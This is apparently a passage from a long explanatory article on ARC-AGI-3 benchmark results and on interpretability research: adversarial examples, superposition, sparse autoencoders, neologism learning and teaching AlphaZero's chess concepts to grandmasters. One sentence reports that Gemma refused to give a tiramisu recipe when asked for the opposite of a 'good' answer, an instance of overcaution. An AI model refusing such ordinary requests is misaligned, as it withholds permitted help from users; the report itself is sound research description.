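In the game ka59, for example, the player has to get coloured pieces into matching sockets. Clicking switches control from one piece to another, and some levels require pushing. Later levels add barriers and pistons. The pistons extend at intervals and can carry a piece through a barrier. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to teach the basics.

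According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers relied only on knowledge nearly everyone has: objects persist and collide, things can fall or bounce, shapes can be symmetrical, and some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things such as keys. People became much slower at Dubey and colleagues' platform game when similar pictures were removed.

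Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models and another 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and share few rules with the public ones, so practice on the public games is less useful.

### How the score works

To set a human baseline, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people played each game, with one attempt each, and a game stayed in the set only if at least two of them finished every level. If the baseline for a level is $h$ actions and a model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

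$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

When the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The designers squared the ratio to penalise players who find the solution by trying everything. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

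At first, the baseline was the number of actions the second-best player took. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, a lucky early choice determined how few actions a player could need. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median among players who completed the level. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the median player took 12, a model that took 24 would have scored 11% before the change and 25% after it. The foundation also raised the maximum score for one level from 100% to 115%, so that an excellent result on one level can make up for a weaker result on another, though the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

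ARC Prize (2026) gave people a score of 100% when it launched the games because people had solved every game, but a typical person scores lower. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at launch that people and machines were not on the same scale. In the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games, so a model that scores 100% has done much better than the average tester. The median also leaves out everyone who failed a level, so on hard levels it reflects only the more successful players.

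Because of the squaring, a model can score low just by being slow. If it finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions, it would score 25%. But slowness alone can't explain the scores below 1% in March. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so every level it finishes earns at least 1/25, or 4%. (The model that needed 100 actions in the example above would be stopped at 50 and score nothing.) A total below 1% therefore means that the model finished less than a quarter of the levels, with later levels given more weight.

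### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives the best scores on the 55 semi-private games. The scores come from the foundation's paper, ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
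| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | – | 100% |

Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

There are two columns of scores because of a dispute over how to test the models. In the standard set-up, a model keeps its visible notes but loses the private reasoning it did before each action. When the record of the game exceeds 175,000 characters, the oldest moves are deleted too. OpenAI objected in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh on every turn. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old moves instead of deleting them, raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's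 30.2%, but that score was on the harder private games.

OpenAI's objection is a good one, because in-context learning depends on what stays in the model's input, and the human players could remember their earlier thinking. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that it was fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not set-ups built for the benchmark. The foundation has since reported results both ways.

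For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard set-up and 96.7% in the other. At that setting the model should have little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably came from a better record of the game. The standard set-up still tests a useful skill, deciding what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% there, so models seem to be getting better at it.

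Smaller and open-weight models are far behind. ARC Prize lists 5.81% for the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small and 0.42% for Muse Spark Open. Some of these models may have played in the standard set-up, but that wouldn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in it. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier ARC benchmarks, in which the solver infers a pattern from a few given examples. Skill at those puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can explore a game and find its own examples.

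Open systems designed for these games can do much better. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. Its designers knew what kind of games to expect, so the result is weaker evidence of how well a general model handles an unfamiliar game.

### Fewer actions than people

In a run at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6%. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need substantially more actions than people, even on games it could solve.

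Lehmann and colleagues measured how close current models come to the fewest possible actions. They had two OpenAI models (GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2) play the 25 public games, using four methods. The human baselines for these games add up to 17,135 actions, and the models averaged between 37% and 48% of that. The shortest known route through all 25 games takes 5,499 actions. With the method that used the fewest actions, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 6,277, which is 14% more than the shortest route, so it used very few actions to work out the rules.

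The public games were online before these four models came out, so the models' training data may have included them. That can't be the main reason for GPT-6.2 Astra's success, though, since it also scored 100% on the semi-private games.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared how quickly people and models understood the games' rules. The researchers recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and analysed 144 successful attempts alongside published records of models. People took an average of 90.8 actions from the first time a rule had an effect to the first sign that they understood it. Models that had help from extra programs, for example to store what they had seen, took 24.4. The true difference may well be smaller, because the researchers asked people for detailed commentary and told them that speed did not matter. The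 researchers could also count a rule as understood only once the player said so or clearly acted on it.

Prior knowledge helped both people and models. People understood 4.0% of the rules before the rules first took effect, by looking at the screen or drawing on earlier levels. For three of the systems that helped models to play, the figure was between 7% and 11%.

### Astra's notes and earlier models' mistakes

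When it has to choose what to remember, GPT-6 Astra writes notes in a shorthand that it makes up as it plays. The note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. Other notes record which square to click for each operation.

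Models from earlier in 2026 often failed to build such a description. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of those two models and found three common mistakes:

- They saw what an action did but not how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern.
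- They mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout and wasted moves on that theory.
- They finished a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported a piece. It took the same theory into the second level, where it didn't work, and never recovered.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on ka59 in July using Tycho, a system built by Lehmann and colleagues. Tycho lets a model write a small simulation of the game, check it against past moves and search it for a plan. On the sixth level, two pistons hung from the ceiling and one stood on the floor. In the model's simulation, all pistons extended downwards, and a search of all 6,888 positions found no way to win. The model then tried a different rule, that each piston extends away from the surface it is attached to. The first move of its new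 plan confirmed this, and the twelfth confirmed that a piston could carry a piece up through a barrier. The model finished in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

This is a clear case of learning in context, because the model turned a failed search into a new rule and tested the rule with moves it needed anyway. But Opus 4.7 had no such tools, so the difference between the two models is partly due to their set-ups. No one has tested whether GPT-6 Astra's notation makes it play better, and the notes may only reflect an understanding that the model would have had without them.

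The newer models still make many mistakes. In 119 successful games by models with helper programs, Liu and colleagues counted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules, of which the models later corrected 451. They counted only 15 in the 144 human games, with 11 corrected, though people put far fewer of their beliefs into words. Comparing a game with familiar ones isn't a mistake in itself. People made analogies to things outside the game in 26% of their attempts, and models did so in 22%. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tested the idea and dropped it. Earlier models tended to go wrong by keeping such ideas after the evidence contradicted them.

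### Which gap has closed?

The strongest models no longer need more new experience than people do on these games. With its most efficient method, GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 250 actions per public game, compared with a human baseline of about 685. Atari agents that train from scratch take 100,000 actions per game, though each action lasts only a fraction of a second.

People and models still come to these games with different experience. The models have learned from trillions of words and may also have practised on similar puzzles. The foundation's paper argues that such practice happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether or not companies intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. A company could have a model generate many similar games and train on them. That would be metalearning, and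 the resulting skill might not extend far beyond such games.

Action counts also don't measure computation. GPT-6 Astra's maximum-effort run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. At those rates, a finished game cost about $35, because people finished 42% of their attempts at the public games.

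The price has since fallen quickly. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the semi-private games for $4,100, or about $75 per game, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.4% for $1,500, or about $27 per game. On the easier public games, Lehmann and colleagues obtained a perfect score from GPT-6.2 Sol for about $31 in total, or little more than a dollar per game. People are therefore no longer clearly cheaper than the models, but they still use much less energy. By a rough estimate, a person's brain would use 0.1 kilowatt-hours over the 25 public games, and the $31 run used between 0.8 and 13 kilowatt-hours. None of these figures includes training the models.

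People also keep what they learn about a game, whereas the models lose it once it leaves their input, unless someone saves their notes. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this kind of memory, because each player encounters each game only once.

ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It notes that the games have fixed goals and that the same move in the same situation always has the same result, whereas real life is more complex and open-ended. Liu and colleagues add that many of the rules have immediate, visible effects. They propose games with hidden states, delayed effects, chance, and worlds too large to model exactly. Such worlds might suit people better. In half of the successful human games, players described at least one rule only roughly, for example by saying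 that an enemy follows the player's path. Successful models did so in 14% of their games, and often recorded exact coordinates and timings, which would be impractical in such a large world.

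## Features that people cannot see or name

People can decipher the symbols in GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC games. But what a network learns through training is stored only in its weights, so anyone who wants to teach it must first find it there and put it into a form people can use.

End-to-end training makes this difficult because it changes the weights only to make the output more accurate. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, express this in a formula for a network that sorts images into two classes. The label $y$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature $f$ turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to average zero over all images. The feature's usefulness is

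$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,],$$

the average of label times feature. It is above zero if the feature tends to be positive for the first class and negative for the second. Training can use any such feature to reduce errors. If the upright bar and the tyre pattern are equally useful for recognising Segways, training has no reason to prefer the bar. Nothing in the formula depends on whether people can see a feature, whether it has a unit to itself, or whether it has a name.

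### Useful patterns that are invisible to people

By changing the pixels of a photograph very slightly, researchers can make a network mistake a cat for a deer, although people see no difference. Many researchers had regarded these altered images, or adversarial examples, as malfunctions. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the changes added real evidence of a deer in a form that people can't see. Their experiment had five steps:

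1. Train a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Give every training photograph a new label. In one version the label was random. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Adjust each photograph's pixels in 100 small steps to make the network give the new label. Spread evenly, the largest change allowed would alter each colour value by less than 1% of its range.
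4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, from the ImageNet collection. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
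| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, the cats in the last row's training set would seem to be mislabeled as deer. A network that learned to call cats deer would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. But the second network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. It must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also applied to photographs of real deer.

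The result with random labels is higher but slightly less clear, because a later analysis by Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy could come from visible features. An altered photograph may look very slightly more like its new class. This can't explain the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. The animal scores also need some caution, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in the nine classes. Unless the test set was balanced, always answering "dog" would score about 58%.

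Other networks can learn these patterns too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other designs of network on the altered photographs. The designs that learned most from the photographs were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network, which suggests that these designs and the original network normally rely on similar patterns.

Training a network on photographs altered by the small changes that mislead it most can make it ignore such patterns. On CIFAR-10, this adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.3% to 90.8% and raised accuracy on adversarial examples from zero to 70.9%. The 4.5-point drop in ordinary accuracy is a rough estimate of what the fragile patterns add, though some of it may be because adversarial training needs more data.

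Some adversarial examples may still be plain malfunctions. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which do not. It agrees that networks can learn the fragile patterns even when the visible features contradict them.

Enlarging the changes would make them visible, but they look like noise. This may be because each change contains faint traces of many features, which the network stores in the same units.

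### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a layer can hold more features than it has units, which they call superposition. A simple case has three features and two units. Suppose the features are a wheel, an upright bar and a spout, with these directions:

$$\phi_{\text{wheel}} = (1,\ 0), \quad \phi_{\text{bar}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \phi_{\text{spout}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

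The feature directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A photograph that shows only the bar gives the activation vector (−0.5, 0.87). To read off a feature, the network multiplies the vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. It then sets negative readings to zero, an operation called ReLU.

| The photograph shows | Activation vector | Readings for wheel, bar, spout | After ReLU |
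|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Wheel and bar | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Wheel, bar and spout | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers the right two at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. The first unit is positive for wheels and negative for both bars and spouts, so it has no single meaning.

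Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two units and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five. Training led the features to share units because sharing reduced the total error. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how far results from these small networks apply to real ones, but they report that units with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

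Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain the invisible patterns by superposition, in which features share units. If "deer" shares its units with hundreds of other features, small nudges to those features can add up to a strong false reading for "deer". The change would look like noise because the nudged features are otherwise unrelated. A second network could still learn from such changes because the features are useful. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 units, more superposition generally made the networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, and had to measure superposition indirectly.

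The two explanations are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training removes a network's fragile features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same units. On artificial data, where the researchers had chosen in advance which features were fragile, training removed exactly those. Under either explanation, the network recognizes deer partly by something that nobody could point out in a photograph.

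### The same network in other coordinates

Even a layer with enough units for all its features may not give each feature its own unit. Suppose one unit measures wheels and another the upright bar, and the next layer computes a Segway score of 3 × wheels + 1 × bar. A photograph with values (2, 1) scores 7. Now rotate the two units' axes by about 37 degrees, so that the units measure

$$u_1 = 0.8\,\text{wheels} - 0.6\,\text{bar}, \qquad u_2 = 0.6\,\text{wheels} + 0.8\,\text{bar}.$$

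The same photograph now gives (1, 2). If the next layer's weights rotate in the same way, from (3, 1) to (1.8, 2.6), the score is 1.8 × 1 + 2.6 × 2, which is again 7. The scores agree for every other photograph too, because the second layer undoes the rotation. For a rotation $R$, next-layer weights $W$ and an activation vector $z$,

$$(W R^{-1})(R z) = W z.$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that this works for any reversible linear change of coordinates. All these versions of the network make the same predictions and therefore the same errors, so a training signal based on errors gives no advantage to the version whose units people can name.

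An operation such as ReLU between the layers limits this freedom. For a photograph with values (1, 2), ReLU changes nothing and the score is 5. After the rotation, the units have values −0.4 and 2.2, ReLU changes the −0.4 to zero, and the score becomes 5.72. Swapping the two units would still leave the output the same, as would doubling one unit and halving the weight that the next layer gives it, but most rotations would change the output. ReLU therefore makes training somewhat more likely to line features up with units, though superposition can still prevent that. The effect applies to the units of convolutional networks and to some layers of a transformer, but not to the vectors that represent words or to the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results.

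Rotation moves the direction for "wheels" but doesn't destroy it, and a researcher with labelled photographs of wheels could find it again. Finding a feature that nobody has labelled is harder, because different sets of concepts can explain the same activations equally well. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example. Imagine a layer with two possible states, U and V, each of which occurs half the time. In one account, two concepts are equally common, and one always produces U while the other always produces V. In another account, one concept is present three quarters of the time and produces U in two cases out of three and V in the third, while a second concept is present the rest of the time and always produces V. Both accounts predict U half the time, since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. But when the layer is in state V, only one concept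 is possible under the first account, while under the second each concept has a 50% chance of being present. Researchers have to make further assumptions about what concepts are like to choose between such accounts.

### Pulling features apart with sparse autoencoders

The main tool for this job, the sparse autoencoder, assumes that only a few features are active at a time. It is a small network that trains on the activation vectors of the network under study. For each vector $z$, it calculates the strengths $a_i$ of a long list of candidate features, none of them negative. It then rebuilds the vector from the candidates' directions $d_i$. Leaving out a constant term, the rebuilt vector is $\hat z = \sum_i a_i d_i$. Training adjusts the directions, and the method of calculating the strengths, to make this loss as small as possible on average:

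$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a charge for every feature used, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

Because of the penalty on total strength, the method could find the upright bar in the triangle example without any labels. To rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) from directions along the two units, the autoencoder needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. A single candidate that points in the bar's direction rebuilds the vector just as exactly with a strength of only 1, so its penalty is smaller. Afterwards, people or a language model can look at the inputs on which a candidate is strongest and give it a label, such as "legal terminology".

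For years, researchers had no good way to check whether the candidates were the network's real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were common and many were rare, all four kinds of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the best found 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a problem for teaching because experts are more likely to have overlooked a rare feature than a common one.

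The same researchers then tested autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared them with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions did almost as well:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
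| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the partly random version that did best on several tests, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random start. This leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, so the result doesn't mean that trained features are no better than noise. But high scores on these tests are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The labels are especially suspect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a conference paper from the same year whose title states that automated scores "Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers". Squires and Ravikumar note that an autoencoder can also find very different features in the same data if it starts from different random values.

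Results on practical tasks were already disappointing in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's units fitted to labelled examples, so the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual data sets, but that adding them to those methods brought no consistent gain.

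These comparisons count less against the hope of learning something new from a network, because a linear probe needs labelled examples and so can find only concepts that people already have. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, recommends subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. This method has the same limit, because someone has to know how the prompts should differ. A sparse autoencoder needs no such guidance. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tested sparse autoencoders on discovery, using them to look for misleading correlations and mistakes in data sets, and simple methods achieved similar results.

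Anthropic continues to develop sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool and describes a new version. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) presents a method that turns activations directly into text, because the output of older tools is complex and needs interpretation.

### Why a label is not a lesson

Suppose an autoencoder finds a feature in the Segway detector, and a language model labels it "fine diagonal pattern in the tyre tread". The label may be accurate but useless to people, because they can't see the tread from across a street. They also may not know how much weight to give the tread when it suggests a Segway and the handlebar does not. Similarly, a pathologist who learns the name of a tissue feature still has to recognise it on a slide, and a chess player who hears a concept described still has to find the move that applies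 it.

The usual score for a label measures how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. It doesn't test whether the label helps people learn the feature, so a label could score highly and still have no effect, or do harm, in a teaching test with people.

The label may also describe only the part of a feature that people recognise. If a feature combines the shape of a deer with a pattern people cannot see, the label "deer" fits almost every photograph that activates the feature, but it omits the pattern that helps the network classify images people get wrong. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

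### New words for a model's concepts

Familiar words can also mislead when used as labels, according to Hewitt and colleagues, who propose coining new words for machine concepts. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. People may assume from the name that the unit measures what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that it might not. They could also use the new word in ordinary sentences to ask for more of the concept, less of it, or a combination with something else.

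To try this out, they added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an earlier model in the same family as Gemma-2-2B. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the numbers for the new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one test, the new word stood for answers that Gemma itself would rate as good. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them out of five, and training linked the word to the highest-scoring answers. When the researchers asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 on average. When they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good, the average was 3.2. The training had included no negations, so the model had combined the new word with words already in its vocabulary.

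The researchers could also learn what the word meant by reading the answers. Gemma's "good" recipe for tiramisu was effusive and richly worded, but when asked for the opposite, it refused to give a recipe. People can learn about a model this way, though here they learned only a small fact about Gemma's preferences.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a later version of Gemma new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence answers. On average, a new word produced 92% of the change in behaviour that the training examples showed. The model could also describe the new words in English, although it had never trained on descriptions. Replacing the words in the prompt with these descriptions still produced 83% of the change.

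Some descriptions worked for models but would mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant "one sentence long". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request shortened the answers of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. An explanation can evidently work on models and mean nothing to a person, so testing it on models can't replace testing it on people.

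Neither study tested whether people had learned a new concept. Most of the words taught a model something that people already understood, which is easier than teaching people a concept that only the model has. People can produce examples of flattery, for instance. For a concept that only the model has, the model would have to supply the examples, and people would have to work out what they had in common. Hewitt and colleagues expect this to become more necessary as models improve. They reject the view that people's and machines' concepts will converge, arguing that a machine with superhuman skill must know something that people do not.

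### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, has a more ambitious hope, which Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) describes in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. People could train a network to predict data, examine what it had learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do themselves, instead of building AI systems that act in the world. Olah calls this microscope AI. Its attraction for safety is that people would still choose every action. For example, a microscope applied to Google Translate would give people the knowledge of languages that the system uses to produce translations, which might teach a linguist something new.

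Olah expects networks to become easier to understand as they approach human ability, because better networks form clearer concepts. Beyond that point, he expects the concepts to remain clear but become alien to people. If so, a network's concepts would be hardest to understand where people had the most to learn from them. The invisible patterns in CIFAR-10 suggest that the difficulty starts earlier, since a network can use features people can't see even for a task people find easy, such as telling cats from deer.

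Olah also thinks that a full account of a network might be as long as the source code of the Linux operating system, though people could understand it. A person can't hold that much in mind at once, so a teacher would still have to choose which parts to teach. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he agrees that systems that act by themselves would probably outcompete microscopes. He hoped that better tools, or a change in the priorities of AI research, might make the approach practical anyway.

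Training networks to rely on features that people can perceive would make what they learn easier to understand. Ilyas and colleagues suggest building human priors into training for this reason, and adversarial training is a crude version of the idea. But this approach discourages the network from using some features it could have learned, possibly including ones that no person has noticed.

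## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for features that no person has noticed, because people have studied the game for centuries and programs now play it far better than anyone. Schut and colleagues searched for such features in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They tried to teach what they found to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lessons than before, but the study was very small and had no comparison group.

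### Knowledge that only the program has

Schut and colleagues write $M$ for machine knowledge and $H$ for human knowledge. Most research on explaining networks deals with the overlap, $M \cap H$. Anything new that people could learn from a machine would have to come from $M - H$, the machine knowledge that people lack.

AlphaZero's concepts overlap heavily with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the program's activations, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. The overlap may be smaller in the layers closest to a network's decisions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of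 the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may have dropped information no longer needed to choose a move.

A program can find a surprising move by examining far more continuations than a person could, so the surprise alone doesn't prove that the program uses an idea people lack. Schut and colleagues' main example of machine-only knowledge is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's team put the chance that a person would play it at one in 10,000, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026). Schut and colleagues accept that superhuman play may come partly from computing power, which nobody can teach. They were looking for ideas that a person could use again in other positions, including new ways of combining familiar ideas.

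Chess players had already found some of AlphaZero's ideas by studying its games. For example, it often advances the pawn in front of its rook to restrict the opposing king. Schut and colleagues object that people who study the games interpret them using concepts they already have. The researchers wanted a method that starts from the network instead.

The researchers chose which layers of the network to search by comparing positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They fed the positions into AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activation vectors covered in each layer. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which belongs to the part that chooses moves, AlphaZero's games covered 6,771 and the human games 6,544. The raw board positions showed no such difference, with 728 directions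 for AlphaZero and 730 for people. The researchers therefore searched layers 19 and 23.

The extra directions are weak evidence of extra concepts. Both sets of positions went through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison shows which patterns arise in human games, not what grandmasters understand. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely use it because opponents avoid positions that allow it.

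### From a line of play to a vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to build a tree of moves and replies. One path in the tree is the line AlphaZero chooses, and others are lines it rates as worse.

In one position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side. This is slow and gives Black a chance to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. If such a plan is based on an idea, the network should contain some trace of that idea throughout the chosen line, and a weaker trace or none in the worse lines.

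Let $z_t^+$ be the activation vector after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the activation vector after $t$ moves of a worse line. Schut and colleagues look for a vector $v$, of the same length, that solves this problem:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T.$$

The product $v \cdot z$ gives each position a score, like the readings in the wheel, bar and spout example. The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the worse line at every step up to the last, $T$. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the numbers in $v$, ignoring minus signs. Making this sum as small as possible sets most of the numbers to zero, much as the penalty in a sparse autoencoder does, and is meant to keep irrelevant information out of the concept.

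As printed, the problem has a trivial solution, because a vector of zeros meets every condition and has the smallest possible sum. The method must therefore also require the chosen line to win by some margin. Here is an invented case with three units, two steps and a margin of 1:

| Step | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0, −0.4) |
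| 2 | (1.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.4) |

The vector (2, 0, 0) gives the chosen line a lead of 2 × 0.5 = 1 at both steps. A vector with a smaller sum would give a lead below 1, since no unit differs by more than 0.5. The method gives the third unit a weight of zero because that unit favours the worse line at the first step and the chosen line at the second.

A plan may also be good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. In these cases the researchers reverse the inequality, so that the chosen line must score lower. If AlphaZero rates two lines about equally, they discard the pair, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also compare the chosen line with several worse lines that branch off at different moves. Each comparison adds conditions, so the vector is less likely to reflect an accident of one line or a mixture of several concepts.

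The method needs no labelled examples, so it can find concepts that nobody has named. But many vectors can meet the conditions, because a line of ten moves compared with three others gives at most 30 conditions, while a vector in layer 19 has 16,384 numbers. Many of the vectors the method found applied to only one position or represented concepts people already had.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

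Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if another network could learn it. They first collected its prototypes, positions in which the same vector also separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. The student was a version of AlphaZero saved earlier in training. It had to know chess but not the concept, so they used the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

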